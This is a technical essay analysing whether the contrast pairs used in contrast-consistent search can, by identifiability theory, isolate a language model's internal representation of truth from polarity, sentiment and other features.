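# Do contrast pairs identify truth? Paired-sample identifiability theorems applied to truth probing

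## Contrast-consistent search and what it means to identify truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for testing whether a language model's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Most methods of this kind learn from examples that people have labeled true or false, but CCS uses unlabeled pairs of texts with opposite truth values, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". It looks for a quantity inside the model that takes opposite values on the two texts in every pair.

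Contrast-consistent search uses no labels because human judgement fails on the questions where it is most needed. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to earn good ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. If such a model's internal state still encodes the correct answer, a method that extracts it without human help could be useful on questions that people cannot check.

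Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them. Several of its theorems cover paired data and were mostly developed with images in mind. No published work appears to apply these theorems directly to CCS pairs, although the fit is close. CCS uses pairs to separate truth from everything else a model represents, and the theorems specify when pairs are enough to separate one hidden variable from the rest.

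### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces an activation, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, so researchers usually use it to represent the text. We denote the activation of a text $x$ by $\phi(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$.

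A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the text off the activation. A linear probe has the form

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + c), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction in activation space, $\theta^\top\phi(x)$ measures how far the activation lies along it, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Supervised probing chooses $\theta$ and $c$ so that the outputs reproduce a set of labels. CCS uses the same kind of probe but chooses $\theta$ and $c$ differently. Either way, a good probe can exist only if some direction separates true inputs from false ones. Burns and colleagues point out that this requires the model to be able to evaluate whether the statement is true, and to actually do so while processing that text.

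### The procedure

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) illustrates contrast pairs with the question "Are cats mammals?" Appending each answer gives the pair: $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes." and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No." One of the two is true, but the method uses no label indicating which. Other tasks need other answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the sentiment of a review. The model processes the two texts separately, with its weights fixed, and the experimenter records $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

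The two members differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would output nearly one on every $x^+$ and nearly zero on every $x^-$. It would look perfectly consistent and carry no information about truth. To guard against this, Burns and colleagues centre each side on its own mean:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

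where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts. After this side-wise centring the two sides no longer form two separate clusters. (They also rescale the activations, a step they describe as inessential.) The subtraction takes away what the answer word does on average. An effect of the word that varies from question to question survives it.

Applied to the centred activations of pair $i$, the probe gives two outputs, $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

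$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term comes from the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither output is close to zero. The confidence term is also insufficient on its own, because a probe could satisfy it by outputting zero for every text.

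| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Burns and colleagues run the minimisation from ten random starting directions and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels. To answer a question they then average the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

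$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\right],$$

and compare the result with 0.5. Fry and colleagues noticed that this rule simplifies. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i^+ > p_i^-$, and since $\sigma$ is increasing, that happens exactly when $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)) > 0$. The constant $c$ cancels, and the prediction depends only on the pair's difference vector. They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one dataset the outputs from the encoder of a model called UnifiedQA looked far more confident than those from its decoder, yet the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

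The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Replacing $\theta$ and $c$ by $-\theta$ and $-c$ turns every output $p$ into $1-p$. This leaves the consistency loss unchanged, and also the confidence loss when the two outputs sum to one, as the first two rows of the table illustrate. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues take whichever reading gives the higher accuracy, which uses the labels and means that no score can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to settle the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so their conjunction is false, and the side on which the conjunction lands is the false side. This works only if the model can also evaluate compound statements.

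### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which ranged from the sentiment of reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both answers came out equally often (calibrated zero-shot), and 83.7% for a supervised probe. These averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Another experiment was relevant to the original motive for CCS. Adding a prefix of absurdly wrong answers cut UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unfamiliar.

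Comparing CCS with a 50% baseline also overstates its performance somewhat. When Fry and colleagues ran CCS on five datasets with activations from three models, it averaged 71%, but randomly chosen directions averaged 64%, presumably in part because scoring uses whichever sign gives the higher accuracy. The first principal component of the difference vectors, the direction along which they vary most, reached 73% without a consistency loss. They concluded that CCS succeeds because of the paired data and that the particular loss is not essential. If they are right, an analysis of CCS should focus on the pairs.

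Later measurements show that the accuracy of CCS depends heavily on the dataset. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using one middle layer of Llama-2-7b. With activations from the answer token, accuracy was 99% on statements about cities and 100% on numerical comparisons, but 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a similar test, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between starts. Schouten and Bloem attribute this instability to the data rather than to a poor optimiser. In their analysis, CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs fail to isolate a single contrasting feature.

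CCS is an early method of its kind, but researchers still build on it, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search instead for a set of labels that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. They report that their method matched training on correct labels on two benchmarks. They also built a task that no such method could solve, in which, under a secret rule, the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance. Consistency alone did not pick out the intended concept there, because the concept did not already stand out in the model.

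### Identifiability

Accuracy measures how often a probe agrees with the labels of some dataset. A probe for a feature that happens to accompany truth in that dataset can score just as well, and come apart from truth elsewhere. Identifiability concerns what the data could settle even in unlimited supply. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A statistical model with parameters $\omega$ assigns a distribution $P_\omega$ to the observations, and it is identifiable if

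$$P_{\omega_1} = P_{\omega_2} \implies \omega_1 = \omega_2,$$

so that two different settings of the parameters never produce the same data.

Their simplest example is a coin. With enough tosses, the frequency of heads reveals a real coin's bias. A computer could instead simulate each toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and printing "heads" whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $m/s$, so no number of simulated tosses can distinguish $m=1, s=1$ from $m=2, s=2$. A better algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model and the kind of data it describes, not of the estimation method.

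The case that matters for probing has two hidden factors. Let $s_1$ stand for how credible the model finds a statement and $s_2$ for some aspect of its topic, and suppose for the moment that both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is a linear mixture $x = As$, with an unknown invertible matrix $A$. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

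Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. So $(u_1, u_2)$ has the same distribution as $(s_1, s_2)$, and a suitably adjusted matrix maps it to the same activations. Even with unlimited data, an analyst could choose $u_1$, which is half credibility and half topic, and no observation would contradict the choice. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that, in general, every rotation of a vector of independent standard normal variables leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

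This problem arises only with normal distributions. Suppose instead that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and each equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then $u_1$ takes the values $-\sqrt2$, $0$ and $\sqrt2$, and whenever $u_1 = 0$, $u_2$ must be $\pm\sqrt2$. The rotated variables depend on each other, so an analyst who knows that the true factors are independent can rule out the rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to recover independent factors from a linear mixture, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates this classical result.

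Even ICA leaves the order, scale and sign of the factors undetermined. These ambiguities are mild for truth. If the order is unknown, truth is still one of the recovered coordinates, but someone has to work out which one. An unknown scale affects only the units. CCS already has the sign ambiguity, and a single statement of known truth value would resolve it. An unresolved rotation is far worse, because then truth may not be any of the recovered coordinates. In this sense, contrast pairs identify truth if every account of the hidden factors that fits unlimited pairs contains the same truth coordinate, up to scale and sign.

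Burns and colleagues argued that truth obeys negation consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to. Schouten and Bloem disagree, because any two-valued feature whose value flips within the pair has the same property. A later proof also shows that probes for arbitrary features can minimise the CCS loss. The objection is hard to refute for the loss alone, so the case that CCS finds truth has to depend on how the pairs are made.

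### What single observations cannot settle, and what pairs add

A neural network may mix its factors nonlinearly, in which case the ICA guarantee no longer holds. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. One construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in the 1950s, takes any two continuous observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and replaces $x_2$ with its rank among the cases that have the same $x_1$. That rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. Any observed variable can therefore be mistaken for one of the original factors.

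Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) made the failure more explicit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. Their proof reuses the rotation above, transforming each factor to be normally distributed before the rotation and reversing that transformation afterward. A representation that separates the original factors therefore mixes up the alternative ones, and the observations are not enough to determine which set is real. The theorem still allows for success in practice where extra assumptions about the data and the learning method narrow the choice. When they trained more than 12,000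 models on images, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

The theorem does not directly cover truth, which has only two values and therefore no density. But two-valued factors can also be impossible to identify. If $v$ and $w$ are independent fair coins with values $\pm1$, then so are $vw$ and $w$, and $(vw, w)$ has the same distribution as $(v, w)$. A statement's truth value is such a product. It equals the truth value of the unnegated proposition times $+1$ if the statement affirms the proposition and $-1$ if it denies it. With no restriction on how activations encode the factors, we cannot tell from single statements whether the statement's truth value or the proposition's is the basic one.

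All these results assume that observations arrive one at a time and independently. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs instead. The first observation in a pair is generated from a full set of factors, and the second keeps the values of a randomly chosen subset and redraws the rest. In the two-factor example, if a pair shares $s_1$, then $(s_1, s_2)$ might go from $(1, 0.4)$ to $(1, -0.8)$. In the rotated coordinates, the same pair goes from about $(0.99, 0.42)$ to $(0.14, 1.27)$, so both coordinates change. Someone who knows that one factor stayed the same can therefore reject the rotation, even though it fits each observation perfectly on its own.

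Locatello and colleagues prove that such pairs determine every factor, up to order and a relabelling of each factor's values. Their theorem requires continuous, independent factors, a smooth and invertible encoding, and knowledge of how many factors change. It also requires that, for each factor, two independently drawn sets of shared factors have a nonzero probability of having only that factor in common.

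The two members of a contrast pair share their topic and most of their wording but differ in truth, so the pair resembles the paired samples used in identifiability theorems. But whoever builds the pairs changes the same things each time, and adding "not" or swapping "Yes" for "No" changes more than truth. Do contrast pairs still provide the kind of pairing that the theorems require?

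## Listing what a contrast pair shares and what it changes

Theorems about paired data assume that some hidden factors have the same value in both members of a pair (the shared set) and that the others differ (the change set). Contrast pairs don't come with this division, so we have to write one down before comparing them with any theorem. Burns and colleagues named two salient differences, the final word and the truth value, which both belong in the change set. They did not mention a third quantity, the truth of the proposition that the question is about, which constrains the other two.

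### Polarity, base truth and statement truth

Consider the sentence "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'." Three signs describe it. Its polarity $p$ is $-1$, because it denies something. What it denies, that "dos" means "enemy", is false, so its base truth $b$ is also $-1$. The sentence as a whole is true, so its statement truth $\tau$ is $+1$. Statement truth is always the product of the other two signs:

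$$\tau = b \cdot p.$$

The example comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who labeled statements by $p$ and $\tau$ and approximated the activation of each statement as

$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation for the statement's topic, $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The formula has no separate symbol for base truth, but multiplying the rule by $p$ gives $\tau p = b p^2 = b$, so the factor $\tau p$ in the formula's last term equals base truth.

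Now take two texts, and mark their values with $+$ and $-$. For each sign, the product of its two values is $+1$ if the pair shares it and $-1$ if the pair changes it. The rule gives

$$\tau^+\tau^- = (b^+b^-)(p^+p^-).$$

If just one of $b$ and $p$ changes, $\tau$ also changes. If both change, the two reversals cancel and $\tau$ stays the same. A pair that differs in any of the three signs therefore differs in exactly two of them, and no pair changes statement truth alone. This follows from the definitions, so neither more data nor more careful wording can change it.

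The rule assumes that a negation reverses the whole proposition. "Some birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" are both true, so inserting "not" into such a sentence does not produce a contrast pair.

Some language models give answers that follow this rule. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim about the same event, such as "John visited PlaceA", must be true or false. They predicted that the answer would follow the product of the two polarities. This product is the rule above, because the assumption settles whether the event happened within the prompt and its polarity therefore corresponds to $b$. Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly for all four combinations of polarity, and Phi-4 Mini Instruct did less well when negation was present. Only three of the seven models,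 including these two, passed the behavioral tests, so the result does not extend to models in general.

### Four ways to build a pair

The table below lists four designs. The entries for the three signs follow from the definitions. The entries beneath them describe typical sentences and may not hold for a particular dataset.

| | Answered question | Inserted "not" | Swapped predicate | Denied complement |
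|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Is the Sun a star? Yes. | The Sun is a star. | The Sun is a star. | 7 is odd. |
| Second text | Is the Sun a star? No. | The Sun is not a star. | The Sun is a planet. | 7 is not even. |
| Polarity $p$ | changes | changes | shared | changes |
| Base truth $b$ | shared | shared | changes | changes |
| Statement truth $\tau$ | changes | changes | changes | shared |
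| Topic | shared | shared | mostly shared | shared |
| Length | shared | changes | mostly shared | changes |
| Sentiment | can change | can change | can change | mostly shared |
| Plausibility | usually changes | usually changes | usually changes | can change |
| A quoted speaker's opinion | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Agreement with that speaker | changes | changes | usually changes | shared |

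Answered questions and inserted negations have the same entries for the three signs. In both designs, whoever writes the pair doesn't need to know the answer, because exactly one of the two texts is true whatever the facts about the Sun. The statement's truth also changes only when polarity does. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* combines the two designs by appending "Yes" and "No" to both a statement and its opposite. Where the opposite contains "not", polarity has two parts, and $\tau = b \cdot p_{\text{not}} \cdot p_{\text{answer}}$. For example, "The Sun is not a star. No." is true because it contains two denials of a true claim.

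When the answer words are "Positive" and "Negative", as they are for reviews, the distinction between $p$ and $b$ is a matter of convention. If the base proposition is that the review is positive, then "Negative" denies it, and the pair changes $p$ and $\tau$. But "the review is negative" is grammatically an affirmation, so the pair can also be described as changing $b$ and $\tau$. Under either description, exactly one other variable changes with statement truth, but we cannot determine from grammar whether a given model represents that variable as $p$ or $b$.

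Swapping the predicate keeps polarity fixed, but base truth then changes together with statement truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses this design to study small language models, partly because negation would mix a polarity signal into the truth signal. Inserting "not" also adds a token and shifts every later token by one position, so the two texts no longer line up.

Swapping predicates also requires some knowledge. Vicidomini acknowledges that whoever writes such a pair must know which completion is correct, so the writing step is not unsupervised. Strictly, the writer only has to know that exactly one of the two sentences is true. Someone who has never tried to factor 9,991 can still pair "9,991 is prime" with "9,991 is composite". But this works only where the two predicates cover every case. "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is a comet" do not form a valid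 pair, because both are false.

The members of the last design have the same truth value, so they do not form a contrast pair. They are useful for comparison because they change polarity while holding statement truth fixed. Schouten and Bloem used such pairs alongside the others. For each city, they wrote four statements, which affirm or deny that it lies in the correct country or in an incorrect one, and formed all six possible pairs. By the rule, two pairs change $p$ and $\tau$, two change $b$ and $\tau$, and two change $p$ and $b$. Schouten and Bloem labeled the pairs only by polarity and truth, although one of the directions they recovered separates the statements by base truth.

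### Factors other than the three signs

Topic is the easiest row. A pair about the Sun stays about the Sun, apart from whatever "planet" brings in that "star" does not.

Adding "not" makes one text in a pair longer, and a probe might respond to the extra token. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* controls for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Its contradiction index rises when a CCS probe accepts both of two opposite statements or rejects both. In larger models, at layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, replacing "not" with "ttt" shifted the index by 0.322 on average. Changing the pairs from strict negations to a mixture that included freely reworded opposites shifted it by only 0.073. The probes therefore responded to more than the presence of an extra token.

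Two statements about the Sun hardly differ in sentiment, but "The food was good" and "The food was not good" differ in sentiment as much as in truth. Schouten and Bloem found the same problem in COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning whose two answers often differ in sentiment.

Plausibility, meaning how likely an ordinary writer is to produce the text, usually changes because true sentences tend to be more plausible. One part of plausibility, how strongly the content words are associated, changes in some designs but not others. It is the same in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" because they have the same content words. Swapping the predicate changes it, since "Bhopal", for example, appears with "India" far more often than with "Peru". A probe that detected only this association could therefore separate true from false in swapped-predicate pairs, but it would fail on pairs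 that differ only by "not".

Language models rely on associations of this kind. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and on versions without the negation. Given a choice of two completions, the models preferred the correct one on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45–58% of the negated ones. One typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird." Zhou and colleagues traced many errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated phrase. Disabling this attention raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated prompts from 45.2% to 65.9%.

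The last two rows concern a text that reports someone's view, such as "Alice thinks the Sun is a planet. Is the Sun a star? Yes." Alice's opinion is the same in both members of the pair, but agreement with her changes, because "No" agrees with her and "Yes" does not. Let $o$ be $+1$ if she accepts the base proposition and $-1$ if she rejects it. Agreement is then $o \cdot p$, which has the same form as $\tau = b \cdot p$.

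The same argument applies to any two-valued property $s$ of the question, not only to opinions. For example, $s$ could be whether the question mentions an animal. The pair shares $s$ and changes $p$, so it changes $s \cdot p$. This product picks out "Yes" for questions that mention an animal and "No" for all others. It would be a strange thing to represent, but it takes opposite values in every pair. The change set for answered questions therefore contains the product of polarity with every two-valued property that the members share, and statement truth is the case $s = b$. Whether a model represents any of the other products is an empirical question.

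### Where the activation is read

So far the entries describe texts. A probe reads the activation at a single token, and what differs there depends on the token chosen.

If the probe reads the activation at the answer word itself, the model's input at that position is "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other, so the two activations differ before the model has computed anything. If both texts instead continue with a full stop and the probe reads the activation there, the token is the same in both, and any difference between the activations must come from information that attention has carried forward from earlier tokens. This removes the direct contribution of the answer word but not polarity, since attention can also carry forward the fact that the answer was "No".

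Vicidomini checked the difference at layer 0, where an activation is just the embedding of its token. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. With a full stop at the end of each sentence, the AUC was 0.500, as it must be when the final tokens are identical. Without the full stop, it averaged 0.534 over six models, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549. The last word therefore did little to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

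The full stop had a larger effect on how closely a single direction matched a full probe. Vicidomini compared a probe trained on the whole activation with a score along the dominant direction of the differences between true and false sentences. The probe's AUC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, and in one model removing the full stop eliminated the gap. Vicidomini thinks that without the full stop, the dominant direction reflects the identity of the final word, because a truth signal would not be so close to one-dimensional in every model. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it directly.

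Schouten and Bloem's measurements on Llama-2-7b likewise show that the answer word makes the contrast stand out. On statements about cities, the first principal component of the difference vectors classified 99% correctly at the answer token and 51% at the full stop. The second component reached 97% at the full stop, so the difference vectors still carried truth there, but some other difference varied more. On numerical comparisons, the first component dropped from 100% at the answer token to 56% at the full stop, where the fourth reached 94%. CCS, by contrast, was as accurate at the full stop as at the answer token on cities, and its average on SNLI was 14 points higher at the full stop.

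Polarity can also become harder to isolate later in a prompt. Doan and colleagues tested whether a 64-dimensional part of the activation carried a particular variable by substituting that part from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed as expected. In Qwen3-8B, the claim's polarity passed this test 88.1% of the time at the last token of the claim, counting only the hardest condition. At the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, it passed 13.3% of the time. The product of the two polarities passed more than 99% of the time in both places. So polarity can change in the text without forming a separate factor in the activation that a probe reads. Doan and colleagues say that, for matching events, they cannot distinguish this product from the model's decision to answer "true" or "false".

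### Fact, the model's judgement and common opinion

"Truth" in the table could mean fact, the model's judgement (whatever its internal state implies about the statement), or what a typical writer would say. The third meaning matters because language models learn from human text. Burns and colleagues wanted the model's judgement, which they describe as latent knowledge.

Each of these gives its own value of $b$. For the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?", fact gives $b = -1$. Many writers have claimed otherwise, so common opinion might give $b = +1$, and the model's value could be either. All three versions of $\tau$ change sign when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", so a single pair can't distinguish them. Telling them apart takes multiple questions, including some that common opinion or the model gets wrong. If common opinion is right on 95% of the questions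 in a dataset, a probe that tracks common opinion will detect fact with 95% accuracy.

Swapping the predicate changes the stated fact within a pair, but a model that has never learned the fact may treat both sentences alike. Vicidomini asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to complete 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, and it completed 64 of them correctly. This is a lower bound on how many of the facts it knows, since a model may know a fact and still phrase its continuation differently. Even so, for many of these pairs there is no evidence that the model's judgement changes.

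The equation $\tau = b \cdot p$ holds by logic for facts, but whether it holds for the model's judgement is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it gave the same answer again in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. These questions are unusual, though, and a model might take the "not" for a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that inserting the negation shifted the model's preference toward the correct completion in 95–98% of their cases, though often not far enough to change the answer. A probe may therefore find a change in the activations that doesn't appear in the output, but this change need not be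 a full reversal.

### Small edits and large changes

Inserting "not" is about the smallest edit that reverses a statement, but it can change the activation in more than one respect. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B combine "not" with the word it negates to form a new representation. Given "not gas", the middle layers promote words such as "solid". They found evidence of this construction in more than 80% of their 648 examples. They also found that the models suppress the negated concept, though this effect is weaker.

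Part of the change is still the same across examples. Yoon and colleagues measured how negation shifts Gemma 3-12B's activation at the last token of the prompt, in cases where the model handled the negation correctly. At one middle layer, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean. A shift with exactly that similarity has about 73% of its squared length along the common direction ($0.853^2 \approx 0.73$). Subtracting the common direction restored the answer to the question without "not" in up to 48.6% of cases and moved the outputs of later layers back toward those for that question. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. In that encoder, adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with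 one another.

Side-wise centring leaves in place the part of the shift that varies between sentences, and this part may include new content. If "The substance is not a gas" activates "solid" and "The substance is a gas" does not, the two activations differ in subject matter as well as in polarity and truth, even though the texts share their topic.

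## Testing the pairs against theorems on pairs that differ in a few factors

Now that we have listed the shared and changed factors, we can check contrast pairs against a theorem one assumption at a time. We start with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues on pairs that share some of their factors. It allows the factors to mix nonlinearly and doesn't require knowing which factors a particular pair shares.

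### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's notation, $d$ factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ determine an observation $x = g(z)$, and the second member of a pair keeps a random set $S$ of $d-k$ factors and redraws the other $k$:

$$x_1 = g(z), \qquad x_2 = g(z'), \qquad z'_i = z_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

As noted earlier, the theorem assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible $g$, and a known $k$, which must be the same for every pair. The remaining assumption, that two independently drawn shared sets $S$ and $S'$ can overlap in any single factor, reads

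$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

These assumptions are enough to recover every factor. Any rival account of the factors must also have $d-k$ coordinates that stay the same within all pairs that share the factors in $S$. A coordinate that depended on a redrawn factor would differ between the two members, so these coordinates depend only on the factors in $S$. If some pairs of images share color and size, and others share color and position, a coordinate that stays the same in both kinds of pair can depend only on color. The same argument isolates every factor if each is the only one that two shared sets have in common.

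The overlap condition requires $k$ to be about half of $d$ or more. Two sets of $d-k$ factors always have at least $d-2k$ factors in common, so they can overlap in a single factor only if $k \geq (d-1)/2$. With ten factors, at least five would have to be redrawn in every pair. Intersecting more than two sets would also isolate a factor, so this is probably a limitation of how the theorem is stated rather than of the underlying idea.

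### The adaptive method and its results

Locatello and colleagues turned the idea into a training method for variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few coordinates and then reconstruct it. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a probability distribution rather than a single value. The method measures how far the two images' distributions differ on coordinate $i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta_i$, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence:

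$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\right).$$

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, and the method classifies the first two coordinates as shared. It replaces each of these with an average over the two images, so that the images agree on them, and then reconstructs both images from the result. The rule does not require a value for $k$, but it assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

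The study trained 9,000 models on single images and 6,000 on pairs. The table gives median scores for DCI disentanglement, which reaches 100% when each learned coordinate carries information about only one factor. The middle column shows the best of six unsupervised methods, and the last shows Ada-GVAE, the main version of the adaptive method.

| Image dataset | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
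|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| MPI3D | 28.7% | 40.1% |

Pairs helped on every dataset, though hardly at all on SmallNORB. The method worked best when only one factor changed. This was true even on Shapes3D, which has six factors and where such pairs violate the overlap condition. The factors in these datasets were also discrete, contrary to the theorem's assumptions. So violations of the assumptions don't reliably predict when the method fails in practice.

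In another experiment, Locatello and colleagues gave an older method the identity of one factor that had changed in each pair, although others might have changed too. The method assumed that nothing else had changed, and its performance dropped, especially on datasets with many factors. Someone who treats "The food was good" and "The food was not good" as differing only in truth makes the same mistake.

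### The two halves of disentanglement

A representation can separate a factor from the rest in one sense and fail to in another. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split the requirement into two halves. Suppose one learned coordinate is meant to represent size. It is consistent with size if it never moves while size is fixed, whatever happens to color and shape. It is restricted to size if a change in size alone moves no other learned coordinate. For an encoder $e$ and a set of factors $I$, consistency means

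$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| e_I(g(s_I, s_{\setminus I})) - e_I(g(s_I, s'_{\setminus I})) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

where $s_{\setminus I}$ and $s'_{\setminus I}$ are two independent draws of the remaining factors, given the same $s_I$. The representation disentangles $I$ if it has both properties.

Shu and colleagues study match pairing, in which the analyst knows which factors each pair shares. They prove that if a model reproduces the distribution of pairs that share a set of factors $I$, its coordinates for $I$ are consistent with $I$. They also give rules for combining designs. Consistency for the shared factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for the changed ones. Consistency for two sets implies consistency for their overlap, and consistency for every single factor amounts to full disentanglement.

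They also prove that pairs sharing $I$ do not guarantee restrictiveness for $I$. Their counterexample uses a rotation, and a version of it works with independent normal factors. Let a pair share $z_1$ and redraw $z_2$ and $z_3$, which are both standard normal. A rival account keeps $z_1$ but rotates $(z_2, z_3)$ through an angle equal to $z_1$. Whatever the angle, the rotated factors are still independent standard normal variables, so the rival predicts exactly the same pairs. Yet its second and third coordinates now depend on $z_1$. The coordinates for shared factors are therefore free of the changed factors, but not the other way round. (In their own proof, Locatello and colleagues argue that both groups separate even when $S$ is fixed. The rotation contradicts half of that step, but their conclusion survives, because the argument from overlaps uses only the coordinates that stay the same.)

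A truth probe must be consistent, meaning that its output should depend on whether a statement is true and stay the same when topic, wording and polarity change. Restrictiveness is a condition on all the other coordinates of a representation, and a single probe has no other coordinates. Contrast pairs change truth and share topic, so they guarantee that the coordinates for topic will not respond to truth, which is no use to a single probe. They don't guarantee that the coordinate for truth is unaffected by topic.

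The products $s \cdot p$ from the previous section, which combine polarity $p$ with a shared property $s$, are the two-valued counterpart of the rotation. The experimenter knows which text says "Yes", and so in effect has a label for $p$. The experimenter can use this label to recognize and remove polarity, as side-wise centring tries to do, but the label does not distinguish truth, $b \cdot p$, from the other products.

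In practice, consistency and restrictiveness tend to occur together. They were strongly correlated across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on Shapes3D, even though most of the training pairs and labels guaranteed only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' own biases but do not explain it further. A probe may therefore be consistent with truth even if no theorem explains why.

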